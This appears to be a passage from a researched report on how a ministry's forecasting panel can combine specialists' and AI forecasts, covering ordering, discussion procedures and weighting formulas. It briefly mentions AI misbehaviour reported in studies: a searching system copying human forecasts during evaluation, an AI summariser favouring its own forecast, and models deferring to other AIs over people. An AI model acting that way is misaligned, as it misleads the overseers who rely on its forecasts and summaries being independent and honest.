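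Each side could also submit 40 official versions of its combined forecast. SAGE's best version scored 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, and the control group's best scored 0.3398. That is an improvement of about 10 percent, the same figure IARPA gives for the whole programme. But SAGE's best version combined its own users' forecasts with the control group's, so it drew on about twice as many people. The researchers later recalculated the scores, adding one component at a time.

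| What went into the combined forecast | Lead over the control group's best | Share of the full lead |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, with SAGE's averaging rule | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group's and SAGE users' forecasts, with SAGE's averaging rule | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, plus the models' own forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

More people and a better averaging rule therefore account for about 97 percent of the lead. The models may have contributed more than the remaining 3 percent, because 357 of SAGE's users could see a model's forecast on some questions and may have given better answers as a result.

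On the questions that the researchers' strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model's forecast scored 6 percent better than those of people who couldn't. On the same questions, adding the models' forecasts by calculation improved the score by 2 to 3 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, but taken at face value they favour showing the forecast over keeping it separate.

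That result may not carry over to a panel today. SAGE's users gave the models a weight of only about 0.14. Panellists who gave a much better AI a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 would lose far more of their independence. The trial also didn't test showing people the AI forecast after they had recorded their own.

The SAGE results give a good reason to use both AI and human forecasts on every question. SAGE's best model and the best human average tended to do badly on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. The researchers found no clear pattern in the questions, such as their topic or data, that would predict which source would do better, so an organiser who tries to choose one source for each question will often choose the wrong one.

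The models helped most when human forecasts were scarce. When the researchers deleted users at random, to imitate a platform with more questions than its people could cover, combined forecasts lost less accuracy if they included the models. SAGE's best version gave a model's forecast the weight of eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on others, so the model's share of the total weight grew as people dropped out. With that weighting, an AI that counted as eight people would have half the total weight alongside a panel of eight and almost three quarters alongside a panel of three.

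Allocating forecasters carefully also helped. In a simulation, the researchers dropped the weakest forecasters as results came in and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This used 38 percent of the forecasts and improved the plain average's score from 0.397 to 0.375.

Any ministry could afford to copy SAGE's training. Some users took a half-hour cartoon course on probability, how the models worked, and the dangers of trusting them too much or too little, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained users did better by 0.56 standard deviations, a large gain for half an hour of training. Because the course covered both probability and the models, it's unclear which part helped.

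### Recording a forecast before seeing the AI's

Most evidence on showing people the AI's answer after they record their own comes from other fields. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's probabilities at once. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement before seeing them and could then revise it.

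| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

People who saw the AI's answer at once followed it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate, better than either group. The study had too few radiologists to detect small differences in accuracy.

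The radiologists who judged first revised only 5 percent of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. If an organiser collects independent forecasts and then relies on panellists to take the AI's forecast into account, the panel's final forecasts may therefore reflect very little of the AI's information. This matters less if the organiser combines the AI's forecast with the panel's forecasts mathematically.

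Judging first also took no extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected judging first to slow people down. However, the radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful.

The way the software presented its answer also mattered. It put a red flag on any finding it gave a probability of 0.60 or more. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 20 percent reported findings just below that threshold and 48 percent reported those just above it, although the probabilities were almost the same. Staff who show a panel an AI forecast should give the number and leave out labels such as "likely to hold".

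The paper reviews earlier experiments with the general public, which had mixed results on whether people should answer before seeing the AI's advice. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people committed to an answer first, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people then relied less on wrong advice. Another study, by Fogliato's team, found no difference. The effect on accuracy is probably small, so the best reason to collect independent forecasts first is that the organiser can then combine them with the AI's.

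### Advice rarely beats the better forecaster alone

Two large reviews suggest that giving people an AI's answer and letting them decide is a poor way to combine the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between set options, the shortfall was 0.27.

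The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review tested different tasks with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. SAGE's results fit that explanation, since only its skilled forecasters clearly gained from seeing the models' forecasts.

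In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The shortfall is therefore evidence against using AI output as advice, and an organiser can't infer from it how well a calculated average would do.

Language models have not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Fifty-four experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 once the researchers removed outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The review also mixes very different outcomes,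 such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, so its averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a forecasting panel. But both reviews found the same pattern, with the combination beating people alone and falling short of the better performer, even though they share almost no studies.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For a panel, the AI might estimate how often similar truces have lasted while the specialists judge whether a militia commander will obey orders. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

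The same problem appears when the AI receives the advice. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked two models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, then gave each model the human crowd's median forecasts and let it revise its own.

| Brier score, lower is better | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
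| Model's forecast after receiving the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Seeing the human median forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent. The models moved in the right direction, and moved further when the gap between their forecasts and the median was larger, but averaging their original forecasts with the median was more accurate than letting them decide how far to move.

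This is thin evidence for a panel in 2026. The models date from 2023, and Schoenegger and colleagues added the comparison with the average after planning the study. Their significance test also treats three runs on each question as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than 31 questions can support. Still, the result agrees with the two reviews. When the panel and the AI forecast separately and a formula combines their forecasts, the combined forecast doesn't depend on how well the panelists use advice.

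### Asking another person to break the tie

An organiser who doesn't want a formula to have the last word can use a tie-breaking method. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. The final answer is therefore always one that a person gave, and nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI.

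In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this method with showing people the AI's answer. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

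The gain came from cases in which the AI was right.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's answer chose correctly | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breakers chose correctly | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own, which was a mistake when the AI was right but a good decision when it was wrong. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend, but they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI on hard cases. Across all cases, tie-breaking did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. If those gaps stayed the same, tie-breaking would do better overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time.

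Tie-breaking requires another person in about a fifth to half of cases, and the results depend heavily on that person's ability. Weak performers did 17 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about 1 point worse with a weak one. Even when the people who saw the AI's answer also got an explanation of it, tie-breaking did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance.

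The researchers did all this by recombining judgements people had already made. None of their tie-breakers knew that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and a real tie-breaker who guessed this might behave differently.

None of the ten datasets concerns world events, but a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. The paper converted each probability to a yes or no, using a 50 percent cutoff for the human forecasts. Tie-breaking beat a majority vote of three people by 10.4 points on the first set and 4.5 on the second, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on both sets and on the paper's four other datasets.

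A formula in the paper shows when each approach should win. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy of tie-breaking = *h*² + 2*a*·*h*(1 − *h*)

The table uses people who are right 70 percent of the time.

| AI is right | AI alone | Majority of three people | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
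| 75% | 75% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 78.4% | 86.8% |

Tie-breaking beats both alternatives only when the AI is somewhat better than one person. If the AI is much better, including people lowers accuracy. The range of AI advantage where tie-breaking wins is narrower when people and the AI make the same mistakes. The forecasters in the ForecastBench data were members of the public, and the AI had market prices in its prompt, so specialists might come closer to the AI than they did. Nobody has compared tie-breaking with AI advice on geopolitical questions.

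A yes-or-no rule also works poorly for a forecasting panel. If the panel gives the ceasefire a probability of 0.55, the rule treats an AI forecast of 0.45 as disagreement and one of 0.95 as agreement, even though 0.45 is much closer to the panel's forecast.

To adapt this method to probabilities, the organiser could set a gap in advance, say 0.15, and average the panel and AI forecasts when they differ by less than that. When they differ by more, the organiser would ask an outside specialist who has seen neither forecast to make their own, and use the median of the three. This follows the original logic, because the median of three yes-or-no votes is the majority vote. The ceasefire forecasts, 0.675 and 0.40, differ by 0.275, so the organiser would ask the specialist.

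| Outsider's forecast | Middle of the three | Plain average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.458 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.608 |

No one has tested this version. Its weakness is that one outsider, whose forecast is noisier than the average of eight, can discard either the panel's view or the AI's. The plain average avoids that and may well be better. Researchers could find out with little work, because the two forecasting datasets that Berger and colleagues used contain the original probabilities, which could be scored without converting them to yes or no. A ministry that tries the method should also send the outsider some questions on which the panel and the AI agree, so that the outsider can't infer a disagreement from being asked.

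### A recommended order

The evidence favours showing the AI's forecast after the panellists have recorded theirs, while basing the calculation on the independent forecasts alone.

1. Staff run the AI forecaster, save its probability and reasons, and seal them. They keep the panel's numbers away from the AI too, because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, a system that can search may simply copy a human forecast.
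2. Panellists read the evidence without any AI probability in it. Each records a forecast, two or three reasons, and whether a chatbot helped.
3. The organiser calculates the combined forecast with a rule chosen before anyone saw the numbers.
4. Staff show the panel the AI's probability, its reasons and its past record on similar questions. Panellists may revise, and the organiser keeps both sets of forecasts.
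5. Any panellist who finds a factual mistake in the AI's reasoning reports it. If staff confirm the mistake, they correct the material, run the AI again and recalculate.
6. If a large gap remains, the organiser can ask an outsider for an independent forecast.

Using the revised forecasts in the calculation would count the AI twice. If all eight panellists had moved halfway to the AI's forecast of 0.40, the panel's forecast would be 0.54. Averaging the two would give 0.47, and the AI would have three quarters of the weight instead of the half the organiser intended. Having panellists record a forecast before they see the AI's doesn't prevent this. The students in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment did so and still moved well towards the AI's forecast.

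The calculation then leaves out anything panellists learned from the AI's reasons. Step 5 partly makes up for this, because when a panellist notices a factual mistake, the AI's forecast should change too, not just that panellist's opinion. The organiser can also score the panellists' original and revised forecasts as questions resolve. If the revised ones prove more accurate, the organiser can switch to them and give the AI a smaller separate weight.

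The question about chatbots in step 2 matters because withholding the official AI forecast doesn't keep AI out of the panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* notes that since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, any forecaster has been able to consult a language model before submitting. A ban would be hard to enforce and would tempt people to hide their chatbot use, so it is better to ask. If five of the eight panellists say they used the same model, the organiser should treat the panel and the AI as less independent than they look.

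### When to change the order

In an emergency the sequence can shrink to a few minutes. If shelling starts at night and the minister wants a forecast within the hour, three duty specialists can each send a probability by secure message before anyone opens the AI's forecast. The radiologists' results suggest that this first step takes little time. It may also matter more than usual, since the pathology study described earlier found that people rely on AI more under time pressure. Staff should run the AI again before using it, because a forecast from that afternoon won't reflect the shelling. If only one specialist is awake, the organiser can average that person's forecast with the AI's. If a specialist has already seen the AI's forecast, the organiser should note this beside the specialist's own, so that later reviewers don't count it as independent.

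When there are too many questions for eight people, the panel should forecast the ones a decision depends on and those that involve secret information. Staff can use the AI's forecast alone for the rest, marked as such. They should still send the panel a few of these, chosen at random, or they won't know how the panel and the AI compare on the questions left to the AI.

The choice also depends on whether the panel or the AI is clearly more accurate. If the panel has been more accurate than the AI on a type of question, as it might be where panellists read intercepted messages, the 2024 review suggests that panellists will use advice well, and the organiser has more reason to rely on their revised forecasts. If the AI is clearly better, letting panellists adjust its forecast will probably make it less accurate. The organiser should then give the AI most of the weight when combining the forecasts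 and ask the panel mainly to look for factual errors.

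## Running the panel's discussion once the AI forecast is known

The ceasefire panel now has eight independent forecasts, which average 0.675, and an AI forecast of 0.40. Each specialist knows things the others don't, and the AI may have found a report that all eight missed, so they have good reason to talk. But discussion can lead people to agree for bad reasons. Researchers designed procedures to limit that risk long before AI systems could forecast, and a panel can use them with an AI forecast.

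### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects experts' private estimates, sends everyone a summary without names, and asks them to answer again, usually for two or more rounds. The experts never deal with one another directly, so they don't know whether an unusual estimate came from, say, an ambassador.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the controlled comparisons. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of people who never interacted in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies were few and often did not report their conditions,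 so it was hard to tell which parts of the method improved accuracy.

Written reasons are probably one of those parts. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite reviews in which experts' estimates converged over the rounds without getting more accurate. They conclude that real improvement seems to require feedback that includes the experts' reasoning. Their own method, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts talk:

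1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest and then a best estimate. Asking for the best estimate last keeps people from anchoring on it.
2. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates and comments without names.
3. The group discusses what the question means, what the evidence is and why they differ. The facilitator asks people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them.
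4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
5. The facilitator averages the second estimates. Nobody has to agree.

The method is in use today. In November 2026, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues published *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* for people who run rare disease trials.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at one reef. The answer was 0.14. One participant had entered 60 and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. Another had mistaken the reef's location and lowered his guess to 4 after checking.

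Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, and about two thirds of a typical person's changes were improvements. The groups' averages improved less, since only 52 percent of the changes in them were improvements. The groups' ranges were meant to contain the true answer 80 percent of the time, and for the typical group the share that did rose from 69 to 77 percent.

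Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in the IARPA forecasting tournament, where 150 people in groups of about ten answered questions on world events. Most people's scores improved after discussion, and those who commented and shared sources more had better Brier scores. Forecasts within a group were about as correlated after discussion as before, so talking had not made them much less independent. People also became more confident, but those who were more confident weren't the ones who had been more active. The researchers suspect that seeing other people's ranges was enough to raise confidence. Neither study had a comparison group that revised its estimates without talking, so some of the gains may have come from considering the question a second time.

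### When discussion turns into herding

Herding happens when people move towards one another's answers without new evidence. Studies differ on how often it occurs. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites some experiments in which social influence made crowds less accurate and others in which it helped.

The way the group is set up may be part of the explanation. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), a large crowd answered questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual ones. This seems to contradict IDEA's advice against seeking consensus, but the groups worked separately, so averaging could cancel one group's mistake. A ministry usually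 has one panel, and if that panel agrees on a wrong number, there are no other groups' answers to average it with. Private second estimates are therefore the safer choice.

Anonymity removes only some of the reasons people conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) separates conforming to avoid social costs from conforming because other people are probably right. In the classic experiment, everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and participants went along with it in 37 percent of trials. A panellist who submits her second estimate privately has little social cost to avoid, but she may still assume that the AI knows better, especially on an uncertain task such as forecasting a ceasefire. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that people conformed less to robots than to other people on simple visual tasks, but were more inclined to treat robots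 as better informed on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions.

### What the panel should see, and when

If the chair shows only the AI's 0.40, the panellists have nothing to check, and the Delphi research suggests that numbers without reasons mainly produce convergence. But the AI's written reasons may not explain how it reached its number. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent account of an AI system's reasoning can end in a conclusion that the earlier steps don't support, which is hard to spot before the outcome is known. The panel should therefore treat the reasons as a list of claims to check. If the AI cites an artillery movement, someone can find out whether it happened, even if it had no effect on the 0.40.

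The chair can also show the AI's evidence and its numerical forecast separately. Panellists first see the evidence, with sources and points on both sides, and record a new forecast. Then they see the AI's number and may revise again. A change after the first step probably came from the evidence, and a change after the second from the number. This adds a few minutes per question. Nobody seems to have tested it on a forecasting panel, and a one-sided list of evidence would still roughly reveal the AI's forecast.

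The AI's material should come after the panellists have explained their own forecasts. Research on group decisions has repeatedly found that groups spend more time on information everyone has than on information only one member has. Everyone has the AI's briefing once staff circulate it, so if the meeting opens with it, the panel may spend the hour on it and never hear from, say, a specialist who knows a militia commander. But if the AI's number comes at the end, it may be what everyone remembers, so the chair should leave time for the panel to criticise it.

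It's better to label the AI's forecast, show its record beside it, and present it as one source however many runs went into it. Including it unlabelled among the panellists' anonymous estimates would avoid the extra weight that Logg and colleagues found people give to a number labelled as an algorithm's, but panellists then couldn't consider the AI's record or allow for its lack of access to secret reports. They might also recognise the AI from its writing style, and would then wonder which of the other estimates came from people.

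### The AI as critic, summariser or chair

Two large experiments tested an AI helper on a "hidden profile" task, with quite different results. In this task, each group member gets only some of the facts about several options, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
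| What the AI did | Sent a message every 90 seconds, asked quiet members to contribute and kept a tally of pros and cons | Sent a message only when it judged that one would help: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an argument for another option |
| Members' first leanings | All towards the same wrong option | Each towards a different option |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best option | All three members voted for the best option |
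| Success without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Success with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

In the first experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups with the AI brought up about three more of the 30 facts than groups without it. Every member contributed something new in 61 percent of the AI groups, against 39 percent of the unaided ones. The facts brought up pointed to the best city in 63 percent of the AI groups, but only 23 percent chose it. The 8-point gap between the AI groups and the unaided ones in choosing the best city could easily be due to chance. Even with the AI, groups still gave too much weight to the facts about the city they had favoured at the start.

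In the second experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), the AI raised success by 24 points. This AI was a newer model and argued for alternatives when a group agreed too quickly, which may explain the gain. The task may also have been easier, because the members didn't all start with the same wrong preference. Specialists who have read the same cables and lean the same way are probably more like the groups in the first experiment, which the AI didn't help.

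The second result also depends on how Córdova and colleagues counted success. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI, so some of the gain may have come from the AI helping members agree. That would be a drawback for a forecasting panel, where the minister can judge how uncertain the specialists are from the differences between their final estimates.

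Córdova and colleagues also compared private messages to each member with messages to the whole group. Both versions succeeded in 26 of 46 groups, but people rated the shared messages better on seven of eight measures, and some disliked that each member got different messages. Shared messages also let a panel's chair see everything the AI has told the panellists.

**Critic.** An AI can argue against the majority, which should help junior panellists who could harm their careers by doing so. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an experiment on groups with unequal power, a junior member said of the AI critic, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Others doubted that its small effect on decisions was worth the extra mental effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways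 of supporting people in the minority. When the AI passed on their views anonymously, they felt frustrated because the group seemed to ignore those views and nobody knew whose they were. They were more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments. However, senior members noticed that the AI's position sometimes drifted towards the group's, which made it less credible.

A written counterargument prepared before the meeting can't drift in this way. Staff should get it from a different model than the one that made the forecast, and label it as the opposite case they asked for, because panellists may otherwise take it for a second forecast. The AI's 0.40 already counts against the panel's 0.675, so staff should also ask that model why 0.40 might be too low.

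Having an AI summarise the panellists' views saves time, but the summary can lose the views that matter most. On a panel of eight, the one panellist who puts the probability at 0.85 may be the only one who knows of a back-channel deal. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 people on each of ten public questions and had several models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Asking another model to check the summaries is a weak safeguard, because the AI judges' ratings in the study matched people's only loosely. Each panellist should check how the summary presents their own view before the panel receives it.

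*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) goes further and has the AI do most of the synthesis, while a small senior panel interprets the results. One of its four categories of agreement is conditional agreement, which would suit a panel that agrees the truce will hold if the talks resume.

**Chair.** An AI is good at noticing who hasn't spoken. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, 68 percent of the AI's messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25 percent of messages from human facilitators, who were untrained participants. Neither experiment compared the AI with a professional. An AI chair also doesn't need to intervene constantly. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator that had learned its own instructions matched an expert one on task results and on how heard people felt, while taking about a quarter fewer turns.

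There is little direct evidence on forecasting. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which small groups picked baseball players for a team. The results suggested that adding AI agents to the conversation helped.

A ministry would do better with a human chair and an AI assistant that tracks who has contributed and which questions remain unanswered. The assistant shouldn't be the AI forecaster, because its summaries may favour its own forecast. Any AI following the discussion will also see the sensitive information panellists mention, such as an intercepted message. Córdova and colleagues point out that their AI facilitator wasn't given the candidates' ratings, which suggests it could help even when a group can't share sensitive information with an AI, but it read the whole conversation, in which members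 disclosed those ratings.

### AI systems that deliberate with each other

Researchers have also tried the Delphi procedure on groups made up only of AI models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model forecast alone, read the group's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

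| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models gained about 4 percent and copies gained nothing. The gain in the first row is like raising a typical probability for the actual outcome from about 0.61 to 0.62. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction would raise the first p-value to about 0.07. They had expected the models to benefit from pooling different facts, but they couldn't test this because the extra facts they supplied didn't make even the first forecasts more accurate.

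Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared group consensus with plain averaging on 44 questions about the 2026 football World Cup. In each group, three small models from different companies forecast the result alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was closer to the outcome than the average of the 12 original forecasts on 31 of the 44 questions. It was also about as accurate as a prediction market, although the models had no access to news. Groups of three copies of the same model were not tested on the football questions, but they gained nothing from discussion on two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers.

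Google's model alone still beat the groups on the football task. But it had been the weakest of the three at reviewing papers and at detecting sabotage by another AI, so nobody could have known beforehand to rely on it. A ministry that uses several AI systems could let different models compare their reasons before the panel meets, and treat the result as a single AI forecast. If the systems are copies of one model, the ministry should simply average their forecasts.

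These results support the view that discussion helps when members make different mistakes, and specialists probably differ from an AI more than two AIs differ from each other. But the results don't show how a mixed panel would behave, because models change their answers far more readily than people do. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked their models for a private answer after discussing the sabotage cases, 417 of 447 answers repeated the agreed value. The people in the Great Barrier Reef study typically changed three of their 13 best estimates. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found the same tendency, so a simulated panel is a poor predictor of how far the real one will agree.

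An AI that takes part in the discussion may also give too much weight to other AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often twelve models gave in to a majority. The rate was 13.3 percent when the researchers didn't say who the majority were, and 17.4 percent when the majority were other AIs and the models had been told of a divide between AIs and humans. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) did mix people and AI agents, but the groups had to agree on a shared description over 40 rounds. That task has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether mixing people and AIs makes a group more accurate.

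### A second round on the ceasefire

Suppose the panellists have explained their forecasts, and the chair then shows them the AI's evidence. In one item, the monitoring mission's bulletin of 12 May, the mission reported that an artillery unit had moved to within 20 kilometres of the line. The panellists record a forecast, see the AI's 0.40, and record another. Six end with the forecast they started with. The other two each end 0.15 lower, which lowers the panel's average from 0.675 to about 0.64.

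The two look much the same from their final numbers alone. The first has moved 43 percent of the way to the AI's forecast and the second has moved half the way. The chair can tell them apart by the reasons they give on the form.

| | First panellist | Second panellist |
|---|---|---|
| Independent forecast | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| After the AI's evidence | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After the AI's number | 0.60 | 0.55 |
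| What changed your mind? | "The artillery movement. I hadn't seen the bulletin." | "The AI is a long way below us and it's usually good." |
| What would change it back? | "Evidence that this is a routine rotation." | "A higher forecast from the AI." |

The chair checks the first panellist's information by asking whether anyone else knew about the movement, and the panellist who covers the army may reply that this unit rotates every May. If staff confirm that, the first panellist can go back to about 0.75, and staff can correct the AI's material and rerun the AI. If the movement is unusual, the other six should consider it too, and those who already knew about it can say why it didn't worry them.

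The second panellist may be right to defer if the AI has a better record on truces. But the ministry learns little from her new forecast that it couldn't learn from the AI's, and she may have stopped using something only she knew. The chair should ask why she had forecast 0.70. If she says the two army commanders met privately last week, the panel has gained information that neither the AI nor the other panellists had.

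Written reasons can mislead, because a panellist who has simply deferred to the AI can copy a sentence from its evidence as justification. The forecast that panellists record after seeing the AI's evidence but before seeing its number makes this easier to spot. A panellist who cites the artillery movement but moved only after seeing 0.40 was probably responding to the number. If the artillery movement turns out to be routine, the chair can also check whether the panellists who cited it move back, as they should if they relied on it.

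The chair should also count how many panellists cite the same source. If all eight lower their forecasts because of the bulletin, they have only one new piece of evidence between them, and a mistake in it would skew all eight forecasts in the same direction.

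## Calculating a combined forecast

The combined forecast for the ceasefire panel uses only the panellists' independent forecasts, which average 0.675, and the AI's forecast of 0.40. How much weight the organiser should give each depends on how accurate the panel and the AI are, and on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

### When a second forecast helps

Suppose the organiser gives the AI a weight of *w* and the panel a weight of 1 − *w*:

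combined forecast = (1 − *w*) × panel forecast + *w* × AI forecast

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The combined forecast's error is the same weighted average of the panel's error and the AI's. Squaring it and averaging over many questions gives the combined Brier score:

combined score = (1 − *w*)²*a* + *w*²*b* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*c*

Here *a* is the panel's Brier score and *b* is the AI's. To get *c*, the organiser multiplies the panel's error by the AI's on each question and averages the products, so *c* is large when both miss badly on the same questions. Collecting the terms in *w* gives

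combined score = *a* − 2*w*(*a* − *c*) + *w*²(*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

This is lowest when

*w* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

and the combined score is then better than the panel's by

gain = (*a* − *c*)² ÷ (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

Clemen (1989, *Combining forecasts*) credits the first general model of this kind to Reid and to Bates and Granger (1969, *The Combination of Forecasts*). The simpler rule given earlier for one panellist and an AI with unrelated errors is the special case where *c* is 0.

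The AI's forecast should get some weight whenever *c* is smaller than *a*, even if the AI is less accurate than the panel. For example, if the panel scores 0.10 and the AI scores a worse 0.12, the AI's forecast should still get some weight as long as *c* is below 0.10.

| *c* | Best weight on the AI | Gain at that weight | Score with half the weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.0067 | 0.095 |
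| 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.100 |
| 0.098 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.104 |

In the top row, adding the weaker AI improves the panel's score from 0.10 to about 0.093, because the AI does relatively well on some questions where the panel does badly. In the bottom row, the panel and the AI make almost the same mistakes, as they might if the panellists had copied much of the AI's forecast. Adding the AI then barely improves the score, and giving it half the weight makes the combined forecast worse than the panel's own.

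The quantity *a* + *b* − 2*c* is the average squared gap between the panel's forecast and the AI's, so the organiser can measure it before any question resolves. A large gap doesn't prove that the AI is useful. If the AI's forecast were the panel's plus random noise, the two would often differ, but *c* would equal *a* and the best weight on the AI would be 0. The organiser needs outcomes to tell whether the AI's forecasts tend to differ from the panel's in the right direction.

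### A weaker AI that improved the forecast

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. The researchers asked four openly available language models for probabilities without letting them search or see the existing forecast. They then fitted a weight for each source, using only questions that had resolved before the date of the forecast being combined.

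| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, after a statistical correction | 0.0757 | – |
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Best mix of the four models | 0.0873 | 15.30% worse |
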